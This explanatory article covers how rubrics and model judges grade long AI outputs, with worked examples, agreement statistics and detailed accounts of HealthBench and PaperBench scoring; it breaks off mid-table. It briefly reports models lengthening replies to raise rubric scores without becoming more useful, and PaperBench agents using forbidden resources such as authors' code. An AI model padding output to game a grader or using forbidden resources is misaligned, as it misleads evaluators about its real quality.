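# Using explicit rubrics to expose different standards in the grading of long AI outputs

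## What a rubric is and how graders can disagree

A rubric is a written list of requirements for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exam answers, and AI researchers now use them to grade what language models write. Each requirement is called a criterion, for example "tells the patient to call an ambulance". A grader reads the output and decides whether it satisfies each criterion, usually with a verdict of met or not met. Most rubrics also give each criterion a weight, which is the number of points or the share of the score it carries. The rubric author, who writes the criteria and sets the weights, may be a different person from the grader, and either may be a language model. A language model that grades is called a model judge.

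The alternative is a holistic judgment, which is one overall mark or a preference for one output over another, with no separate scores behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), classifies grading schemes by level of detail as holistic, analytic or atomic. Analytic schemes score several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, while atomic schemes use only yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and PaperBench, in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, are both atomic.

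The usual way to turn verdicts into a score, in the notation of *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), is a weighted sum:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Each v is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

An overall mark is harder to interpret for a long output than for a short factual answer, because a grader can like one part and object to another, and the mark doesn't show which. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) count 931 criteria in ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions for AI systems that search and summarise research literature. That is a little over 14 criteria per question. Fourteen yes-or-no verdicts can combine in 16,384 ways, and a single mark reduces these to one number. A grader's opinion of one part can also affect their judgement of another, so that good prose earns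 credit for doubtful facts. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Rao and Callison-Burch give it as one reason for putting each criterion to a model judge separately.

Graders can also disagree because they use the scale differently. Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, describes experiments in which people rated a defendant's conduct from zero to six and also set punitive damages in dollars. Small groups agreed closely on the ratings, but their dollar awards varied widely. A group that gave a four might award $500,000 or $10 million. Sunstein attributes this to people having no shared reference point for what a given sum meant. He notes that a ceiling with verbal labels brings people much closer together, and a mark between 0 and 1 at least has a ceiling, so the effect should be milder in grading. Still, two people who think exactly the same of an answer could give it a 0.8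 and a 0.5.

### An example with two physicians

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his chest hurts, and two physicians grade the reply. Physician A gives it 0.8 and physician B gives it 0.5. Both have the same three criteria in mind: the reply urges emergency care, asks how long the pain has lasted, and uses plain words.

| Criterion | A's weight | A's verdict | A's points | B's weight | B's verdict | B's points |
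|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain words | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.8 | 1.0 | | 0.5 |

A and B give emergency care the same weight and reach the same verdict on it. They also agree that the reply never asked how long the pain had lasted, though B gives this twice as much weight as A does. They disagree on whether the reply used plain words and on how much plain words matter. A reader who saw only the two marks would guess that A liked the reply and B had general doubts about it.

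Anyone can check the wording by rereading the reply, but rereading won't show whether a question about duration deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. Even if B accepted A's verdict on the wording, B's mark would rise only to 0.6, still below A's, so the weights also account for part of the difference.

Equal marks can be just as misleading. Suppose physician C uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, thinks the reply did ask how long the pain had lasted, and finds the wording too technical. C's mark is 0.8, the same as A's, even though they disagree on two of the three verdicts.

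The example overstates how well rubrics reveal existing standards. A physician who gives an overall 0.5 probably has no such weights in mind and might produce different ones a week later. Writing a rubric may partly create the standards it is supposed to reveal.

### Where a disagreement can sit

A and B use the same list of criteria, but real physicians might disagree about what belongs on it. One may want the reply to ask about pain in the arm or jaw, while another cares more that it avoids frightening the patient. Leaving a criterion off the list has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and the finished rubric doesn't show that the physicians disagreed about including it.

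Graders who accept the same list of criteria can still disagree about what a criterion means. Two equally careful readers may differ over whether "uses plain words" allows "angina" if the reply explains it, or whether "consider visiting an emergency department" counts as urging. Software defaults can settle such questions without anyone noticing. The standard instructions in Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software let a model judge count a criterion as met when the output satisfies it only by implication, which a stricter grader would not do.

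Graders can also agree on what a criterion means but disagree on whether this reply meets it. In a long text, this often happens because a grader missed something, and it is the easiest kind of dispute to settle because someone can point to the relevant sentence. Pointing to a sentence can't settle a dispute over how much a criterion counts, like the one over the duration question.

Finally, graders can disagree about how to combine verdicts. As *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, a weighted sum assumes that criteria contribute independently and linearly. But a physician may think that a reply which fails to urge emergency care deserves zero, however plain its wording. A weighted sum can express that only by giving emergency care the entire score. Graders can also disagree about how to score a criterion that has no verdict. Suppose A cannot tell whether this patient would find the wording plain,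 and declines to give a verdict. Under the scoring formula in *Autorubric*, skipping the criterion gives 0.5 out of a possible 0.7, or 0.71, while counting it as a failure gives 0.5.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) quotes a list of causes of disagreement from HealthBench's makers, which includes ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style. The same cause can lead to disagreement about different parts of a rubric. For example, a physician with a low tolerance for risk might add a criterion, read an existing one strictly, give it more weight, or want it to act as a veto.

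### Noise and divergent standards

B's verdict on plain words might be a slip at the end of a long shift, or it might reflect a long-held view about how to talk to frightened patients. A slip is noise, meaning variation in grades that reflects no considered difference in standards. If B holds a different view, the physicians have a divergent standard, which is a stable difference in what a grader thinks a good output must do. A second reading may well remove a slip, but it will not change B's view, and averaging the two physicians' marks would hide that view again.

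The best-known account of such variation is *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021). They use "noise" more broadly, for any unwanted variability in judgments of the same case, and divide it into parts. Level noise is variation in how lenient or severe people are overall, as when one physician marks everything a little higher than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases, beyond their general leniency. For example, B might mark like everyone else except when a reply contains jargon. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case from day to day. They count it as part of pattern noise, and call the part that persists stable pattern noise.

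*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the scheme to cancer radiotherapy, gives the formula that ties these together:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If the standard deviation is 0.1 for physicians' general severity and 0.2 for their reactions to particular cases, the combined standard deviation is about 0.22. Training every physician to the same average severity would reduce it only to 0.2.

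Disagreement between graders counts as noise only if it is unwanted. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. Kahneman's counterexample, in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, is film reviewing, where nobody wants all the reviewers to be identical. Grading a chatbot's medical advice involves both kinds of judgment. Judging whether the reply urged emergency care is close to making a diagnosis, while judging how plain its wording should be is closer to reviewing a film.

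Stable pattern noise may therefore be a real difference in standards that nobody has written down. (General severity may be one too, if a physician thinks medical advice should face a high bar.) There is good evidence that much apparent scatter has this kind of structure. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to biomedical papers on H1 Connect. In a simple model, the experts' general severity accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings and the papers for 18%. The experts had also tagged papers with labels such as "new finding" or "technical advance". Ward and colleagues condensed these tags into six factors and used a model in which each expert could respond differently to each factor. In that model, the individual responses accounted for 49.5% of the variance, general severity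 for 11.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%. When the researchers shuffled the factor scores at random, the share for individual responses fell to 0.6%, so the pattern was not an artefact of a flexible model.

Each expert supplied both the rating and the tags, so the model cannot distinguish an expert who values novelty from one who calls a paper novel only when impressed by it. Papers averaged only 1.2 ratings each, although the results were similar when the analysis was limited to papers and experts with at least two ratings each. The study does show that disagreement that looks random in a simple model can reflect consistent differences between individual experts.

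A habit is not a standard just because a grader follows it consistently. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who refers every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. His referrals are consistent, but he probably wouldn't defend the rule if he had to write it down as a criterion, which is one practical reason to make graders write down their criteria.

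To separate occasion noise from stable noise, someone has to show the same grader the same case twice. HealthBench's physicians never graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell the two apart. The test is easy to run with model judges. Language models often give different judgments when rerun, although Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that an algorithm will produce the same judgments for as long as it stays the same. *Rating Roulette* (2025) treats repeated runs of one model judge as separate graders and measures how far they agree. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had models mark identical exam answers three times. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna's marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.080 of full marks, compared with 0.038 at high effort.

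### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. Its weakness shows when most verdicts are "met". Suppose two physicians each judge 100 replies on one criterion:

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A: not met | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 replies out of 100, which sounds respectable. But two people who said "met" at random nine times out of ten would agree on 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

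κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because each physician faulted ten replies, but they agreed on only two of them. If each had said "met" half the time, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

In real grading data, raw agreement can be high while kappa is low. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in HealthBench, 77.0% of physicians' verdicts were "met" and physicians split on 22.5% of cases. If we pool all the verdicts and treat each case as having two graders, agreement is 77.5% and kappa is roughly 0.36. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a model judge with human graders on chemistry exams and found one criterion with 93.1% agreement and a kappa of exactly zero, a result that a judge answering "met" every time could also have produced.

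Kappa can also understate agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846 for the same answers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the problem starts once one answer makes up more than about 60% of the total, and HealthBench is well past that. When failures are rare, a low kappa may mean only that the sample has too few of them to show whether the graders would recognise the same ones. It makes sense to report raw agreement alongside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

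Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with more than two graders, missing verdicts, and graded scales on which a 2 and a 5 are further apart than a 4 and a 5. Like kappa, it is sensitive to lopsided verdicts.

For numerical scores the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. In Lin's version it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the graders:

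ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + grader variance + leftover variance)

The variance between answers is in the numerator of an agreement coefficient such as the intraclass correlation (ICC), so the coefficient can drop even when graders disagree no more than before. Lin found an ICC of 0.466 on exam questions whose source published no marking criteria, against 0.94 or more on the others. The model judges' marks for the same answer differed by 0.080 on average, about the same as the 0.085 and 0.092 on questions with detailed criteria. The ICC was low because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark. The coefficient also depends on whether it describes one grader or the average of several. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* had an alpha of 0.571 for a single person's grade and an ICC of 0.802 for the panel's average.

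Graders can agree closely, by any measure, and still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges apply rubrics to news summaries. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, the same procedure did not detectably raise agreement even among the judges.

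## How HealthBench and PaperBench turn expert judgment into points

OpenAI released HealthBench and PaperBench in 2025. Both turn expert views of good work into one score per model. That score depends on choices made by physicians, engineers, paper authors and model judges. Some of these choices appear in the rubric, where anyone can read and dispute them. Others are in the selection of test cases, the instructions to the judge or the scoring arithmetic.

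### HealthBench: a rubric for each conversation

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Its rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria.

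Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. They cover things like facts the reply needs to include or jargon it should avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The 34 consensus criteria recur across many conversations, and several physicians validated them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, typically with 12 criteria each. Overall, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation and 15% were consensus criteria. About 30% described something to avoid.

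Each criterion carries points, which are negative if the criterion describes a fault. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a UK government collection of open-source evaluations, illustrates the scoring with a woman who has type 2 diabetes and is afraid of needles, but whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. The table applies that example's six criteria to an invented reply that ignores her fear and makes up a clinical detail.

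| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | met | 5 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | 7 | met | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | not met | 0 |
| Recommends asking her healthcare provider about doses | 4 | met | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | met | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | not met | 0 |

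The score is the points earned, divided by all the positive points on offer:

score = (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / (5 + 7 + 6 + 4) = 8 / 22 = 0.36

Dividing by the positive points removes differences in scale, which were the trouble with the dollar awards in Sunstein's experiments. If a physician doubled every number in this rubric, the scores would stay the same. But each criterion's share of the points still depends on the rest of the list. The fear of needles is worth 6 of 22 points here, or 27%. If the physician added another requirement worth 8 points, the share for needles would fall to 20%, even though the physician's view of needles had not changed.

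Like the plain weighted sum, this formula doesn't let a single criterion veto a reply. A reply that met all four positive criteria but also fabricated something would still score 14/22, or 0.64. The physician would have to give the fabrication −22 points to bring that score down to zero, but OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary for clinicians, gives a range of −10 to +10 for the newer version of the benchmark. A reply that explained the need for insulin, met no other positive criterion and fabricated a detail would score −3/22, or −0.14. HealthBench keeps negative scores when it averages the conversations and restricts only the final average to between 0 and 1, so a harmful reply can lower a model's average more than a blank one.

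The physicians' separate decisions also add up to an overall emphasis that none of them chose. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 8% communication quality. The mix of conversations also affects the emphasis. There are 1,097 conversations on global health and 360 on how much detail to give. Each conversation counts equally, so the first theme has about three times the influence of the second, whatever criteria the physicians wrote.

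Physicians don't usually write replies that satisfy these rubrics. In OpenAI's tests, replies that physicians wrote without AI scored 0.13, while those written with the help of April 2025 models scored 0.48. The standard in the rubric therefore differs from the one physicians apply when they write. The low score doesn't show that the physicians gave bad advice, because a doctor answering a message may leave out much of what the same doctor would list as desirable, and the scores don't distinguish deliberate brevity from oversight.

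### What the HealthBench judge adds

The original HealthBench used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to apply each physician-written criterion in a separate request. If a criterion requires "safety monitoring instructions", the model decides whether a single line about checking blood sugar is enough.

OpenAI compared the judge with 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. The measure was macro F1, which needs some explaining. Take the verdict "met". Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that a physician shares, and recall is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also reaches. F1 combines the two:

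F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the two verdicts count equally even when one is rare. The two physicians in the earlier table, who agreed on 84 replies out of 100, would have an F1 of 0.91 for "met" but 0.20 for "not met", and a macro F1 of 0.56. On HealthBench, where 77% of physicians' verdicts are "met", a judge that marked every criterion "met" would get a macro F1 of about 0.44.

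GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from a rerun on about a tenth of the data. Disagreement among physicians limits these scores, because the comparison counts each physician's verdict separately and the judge must contradict one of them whenever two disagree. With two physicians per case and disagreement in 22.5% of cases, even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of the verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas note that agreement between the model and physicians covers the same range as agreement among physicians, from 55% to 75%.

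A more serious limitation is that these verdicts cover only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the score comes from criteria that appear in only one conversation. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, offers a partial check. Two physicians graded 911 criteria, nearly a dozen per conversation, and agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.756. Their scores for the same conversation differed by 0.235 on average. After their disagreements were resolved, the best model judge reached a macro F1 of 0.851 against the final verdicts, about the same as one of the two physicians. A good model judge therefore seems able to handle conversation-specific criteria too, at least in Japanese and with a newer model than GPT-4.1.

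Changing the judge can still change the scores, even when the physicians' criteria and points stay the same. OpenAI's o3 has a published score of 0.60, and *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.61 for it on a separate sample. Inspect Evals uses a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, as its default judge, and with it o3 scored 0.505 on 250 conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from a published 0.16 to 0.22, and GPT-4o stayed at 0.32. The gap between o3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore shrank from 0.44 to about 0.29. The judge is the most likely cause, although the software and the samples also differed.

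### HealthBench Professional: review by other physicians, and a charge for length

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians with consultations, paperwork and medical research. It has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates. OpenMFM describes three stages for each rubric. One physician creates the conversation, writes the rubric and gives a rating from 1 to 7. Another independently reviews the realism, difficulty and quality of the rubric. An adjudication stage then resolves ambiguities and confirms that the content is clinically accurate and relevant.

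This should catch mistakes and eccentric demands, because each criterion now has to pass review by at least two other physicians. It may also remove a minority view that its author could have defended, and the finished rubric will not record that view.

Task selection adds another standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks come from doctors who deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and that the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. OpenMFM warns that rating difficulty relative to OpenAI's own models may affect comparisons with other companies' models. At launch, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 out of 100. Specialists with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, scored 43.7, again well short of what the experts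 who wrote the rubrics had asked for.

OpenAI also replaced the judge with GPT-5.4 and began averaging the grades of eight replies per task. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), this gives 4,200 grades per model, which OpenAI adjusts for reply length before averaging.

The reason for the adjustment is that a longer reply has more chances to satisfy positive criteria. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company explains that models can use this to raise their scores without becoming more useful. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much extra length was worth, and now subtracts that amount:

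adjusted score = raw score − r × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Scores here run from 0 to 100. The rate r is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for the original HealthBench, which OpenAI now also adjusts for length. A 2,000-character reply keeps its raw score, and a shorter one gains points. The rate is only 0.20 for the consensus criteria alone, probably because recent models already score about 95 on them and can gain little by writing more.

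These are OpenAI's figures for four of its models on the original HealthBench:

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2,145 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.2 Instant has the highest raw score, but GPT-5.5 Instant leads after the adjustment. The 2.9 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 disappear altogether.

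These changes come from a length penalty based on a statistical estimate, not on physicians' verdicts on individual replies. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians as helping to define what "good" looks like, and reports that their feedback on example replies becomes rubrics. The length penalty is the same for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters of necessary warnings. If a physician finds a particular reply too long and writes a criterion about that, the model may be penalized for length twice. But the adjustment is public and simple, so anyone who disagrees with it can undo it.

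### PaperBench: a tree that a paper's author approves

PaperBench sets a much longer task. An AI agent receives a machine learning paper and has to rebuild its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for each of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

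Two research engineers draft each PaperBench rubric, and colleagues review it over several rounds. Then one of the paper's original authors checks it, often over several more rounds, before the final sign-off. The process takes weeks per paper. The author knows things that nobody else does, such as which settings were essential. But the author starts from a structure drawn up by OpenAI's engineers, and has some personal interest in how the rubric describes the paper's contributions. Starace and colleagues asked authors to make specific choices about what matters and how much, and they accept that many other versions of the rubrics would be "no less valid".

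Each PaperBench rubric is a tree. The engineers divide a broad requirement, such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", into narrower ones, and keep dividing until they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge gives each of these final requirements, called leaves, a 1 or a 0. The rubrics have 8,316 leaves in all, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

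Every requirement also has a weight based on its importance, not its difficulty, relative to the other requirements under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the same calculation repeats at each level up to the top.

Here is a small invented tree for a paper that compares a new training method with an older one. The first branch, "the methods are in place", has a weight of 2, and the second, "the main experiment works", has a weight of 3.

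| Leaf | Branch | Weight among siblings | Verdict | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the new method | first | 3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Code for the old method | first | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Code for the experiment | second | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| The experiment has run | second | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| The new method beats the old one | second | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |

first branch = (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75

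second branch = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 0.50

final score = (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.50) / 5 = 0.60

Each value in the last column is the product of the shares along the path to that leaf. For the new method's code, that is 2/5 × 3/4, or 0.30. Adding the last-column values for the leaves that passed also gives 0.60, so a tree is the weighted sum from the previous section with the weights set in stages. An author therefore can't make a branch more important just by dividing it into more leaves, as they could in a flat list with equal points.

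In the example, an agent that leaves out the code for the old method loses the 0.10 for that code and also the 0.30 for the final result, because there is nothing to compare. Someone might think that one omission deserves one penalty. PaperBench's trees put later requirements after the ones they depend on, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the trees don't record exactly which requirements depend on which, and they suggest dependency graphs as an improvement.

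Papers often leave out details that a replication needs, so PaperBench includes an addendum for each paper with clarifications from the author, including which parts are out of scope. The agent gets the addendum along with the paper. Some papers also have a second addendum with reference information for the judge alone. Other general instructions apply to all the papers. For example, experiments that appear only in an appendix don't count, and results need to match the general trend of the original within a reasonable margin.

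The agent doesn't see the rubric. Its instructions say that credit depends on importance to the paper's main contributions and tell it to use its own judgment about what those are. PaperBench therefore partly measures whether an agent can guess the priorities of the paper's author and OpenAI's engineers. An agent that spent its time on different but reasonable experiments would lose points.

### Code, execution and results

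Every leaf in PaperBench belongs to one of three types. A Code Development leaf tests whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. An Execution leaf tests whether a particular step ran when OpenAI copied the agent's work to a fresh machine and started a script that the agent had to supply. A Result Match leaf tests whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, such as a drop in accuracy when one component is removed.

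In principle, Result Match leaves would be enough, since replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give credit for partial progress, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Their counts for the 20 papers add up to 3,674 Code Development leaves, 4,076 Execution leaves and only 566 Result Match leaves. How much each type contributes depends on the weights rather than the counts, but rewarding unfinished work has a large effect on the scores.

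PaperBench's human baseline shows how much a score depends on which requirements count. OpenAI had people with or studying for PhDs in machine learning try to replicate some of the papers, and the best attempts on three of them averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. By type of requirement, they scored 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results. A reader who thinks a replication counts only if the numbers come out right would therefore score these attempts at about 9% instead of 41%. The rubric makes it possible to compute both scores from the same verdicts.

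PaperBench's agent scores are now out of date. The best agent in its main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%, with 35.4% on code and 0.7% on results. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers 93 tasks from 12 research areas, so its scores aren't directly comparable. Its best agent earned a partial score of 59.08% but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks, which suggests that the gap between partial credit and full reproduction persists in newer models.

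PaperBench gives an agent zero for the whole attempt, whatever its score on the tree, if it uses a forbidden resource such as the authors' own code. This happened in 10 of 646 runs. An agent that fails to supply the script gets zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf.

OpenAI also offers a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the Code Development leaves. In the invented tree above, the score would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 if the branch weights stayed the same. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the variant had a correlation of 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark, so they accounted for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in full scores. Some of the mismatch is probably chance, because agents' results varied a lot between runs. On one paper, o1 scored 0.448, 0.229 and 0.098 in three attempts with the same setup. Starace and colleagues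 recommend the variant only as a noisy preliminary indication, so a Code-Dev score is not a substitute for a full one.

### Checking PaperBench's judge

Grading one attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a model judge, originally OpenAI's o3-mini. For each leaf, it gives the judge the paper, the addenda, some neighbouring requirements and the relevant files. If the files are too long to fit, the judge ranks them and reads at most ten. PaperBench instructs the judge to be strict and to treat anything missing as a failure. This standard is stricter than the default in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, and it doesn't come from the paper's author.

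To test the judge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a development set, graded every rubric leaf by hand, and used those grades as the ground truth. o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, while o3-mini cost $66.

The judge, o3-mini, was most reliable on Result Match leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. The agents of 2025 earned nearly all their credit on Code Development, so most of the verdicts that separated one agent from another were of the type it judged least reliably.

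It is also hard to say how good 0.83 is, because Starace and colleagues report no measure of agreement between human graders. They treat the human expert as perfect when they compare the judge's cost and accuracy with the expert's. A second expert might have agreed with the judge on some of its apparent errors. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for high-stakes professional questions, two experts graded the same answers and had a macro F1 of 0.813 with each other, while the model judge that the benchmark adopted averaged 0.801 with them. If experts on PaperBench agreed to a similar extent, its judge would be about as good as a second human. But checking a codebase differs from checking a written answer, so the figure may not carry over.

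Newer judges still have this problem. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many models on criteria for coding and research agents and found substantial noise in their verdicts. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts consistently helped, but each extra vote added less. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* recommends using the same judge for all agents when comparing them on PaperBench. This prevents an agent from scoring higher just because it had a more lenient judge, though the shared judge's verdicts can still be wrong.

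Starace and colleagues also tested shorter trees. Below a certain depth, they merged all the requirements on a branch into one, and the judge gave it a single mark between 0 and 1. For one submission, cutting at the third level reduced the cost of grading tenfold and barely changed the score, but results in other cases were unsatisfactory. They expect that rubrics will need less detail as judges improve. With less detail, however, people who disagreed about a branch could no longer trace the dispute to a leaf that an expert can check in 15 minutes, and they would again be arguing over why a grader chose 0.6.

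## What changes when different authors write the rubric

Starace and colleagues had one author of each paper approve its PaperBench rubric, and each HealthBench conversation has a single rubric. A co-author or a different physician might have chosen other criteria. To measure how much other criteria would have changed the score, someone has to write a second rubric for the same task without looking at the first, because regrading the output with the same rubric can't show this. Language models can write these second rubrics cheaply, so most of the evidence comes from rubrics that models wrote.

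### A rubric as a sample of requirements

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a sample of the requirements a task implies. There are many of these requirements, most of them unwritten, and the rubric author picks some. An output's true score would be the weighted share of all the requirements that it meets. The rubric's score estimates that share from the requirements the author happened to pick.

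The estimate can go wrong in two ways. Item-sampling error occurs when the rubric's author leaves out real requirements or includes criteria that the task doesn't impose. Rating error occurs when the grader gives the wrong verdict on a criterion. Gerek and colleagues found a clear case of rating error in a model judge's scores for four patches (proposed changes to a program's code). All four made the same effective change to a default setting and nothing else, but the judge, using the same rubric for each, gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24.

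Item-sampling error can be just as large even when every verdict is correct. In an invented example, physicians D and E each write four equally weighted criteria for the chatbot's reply about chest pain.

| Requirement | Reply meets it | On D's list | On E's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency care | yes | yes | yes |
| Tells the patient not to drive | yes | yes | no |
| Uses plain words | yes | yes | no |
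| Asks how long the pain has lasted | no | yes | yes |
| Asks about pain in the arm or jaw | no | no | yes |
| Asks what medicines the patient takes | no | no | yes |

D's rubric gives the reply 3/4, E's gives it 1/4, and a rubric with all six requirements would give it 3/6. The physicians agree on whether the reply meets each requirement, and each might accept everything on the other's list.

If authors picked their criteria at random, standard sampling theory would predict how far their scores scatter. Suppose a task has N equally important requirements, the output meets a share p of them, and each rubric contains n:

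standard deviation = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

If each author picks 10 criteria at random from 20 requirements, and an output meets half of the 20, the share of criteria met has a standard deviation of 0.11 across rubrics. With 15 criteria it falls to 0.07, and with all 20 it is zero. Real authors' lists should overlap more than random ones, since nearly every physician would list emergency care.

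The sampling view also assumes a single set of requirements to sample from, which Gerek and colleagues define as those that a maintainer who knows the code would set. Two maintainers may want different things, and two physicians certainly may. Their rubrics then come from different sets, and what the sampling view counts as error may be a difference in standards. The two explanations can be told apart because writing longer lists or averaging several rubrics reduces random scatter but does not remove a difference in standards.

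### Three rubrics for the same coding task

Gerek and colleagues tested their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from real Python projects. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a project's code as it stood before the fix, then writes about ten yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. The criteria fall into four categories: where the patch makes its changes, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids collateral damage, and how the program should behave when it runs. GPT-5.4 then decides whether each patch meets each criterion, without seeing the weights.

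For 100 of the tasks, the agent wrote three rubrics independently from the same instructions. The three sets are almost the same in length and weighting. They average 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria, and the share of weight in each category differs by at most half a percentage point. The researchers then had the judge grade four patches per task, five times each with every rubric.

| | Same rubric, graded again | New rubric |
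|---|---|---|
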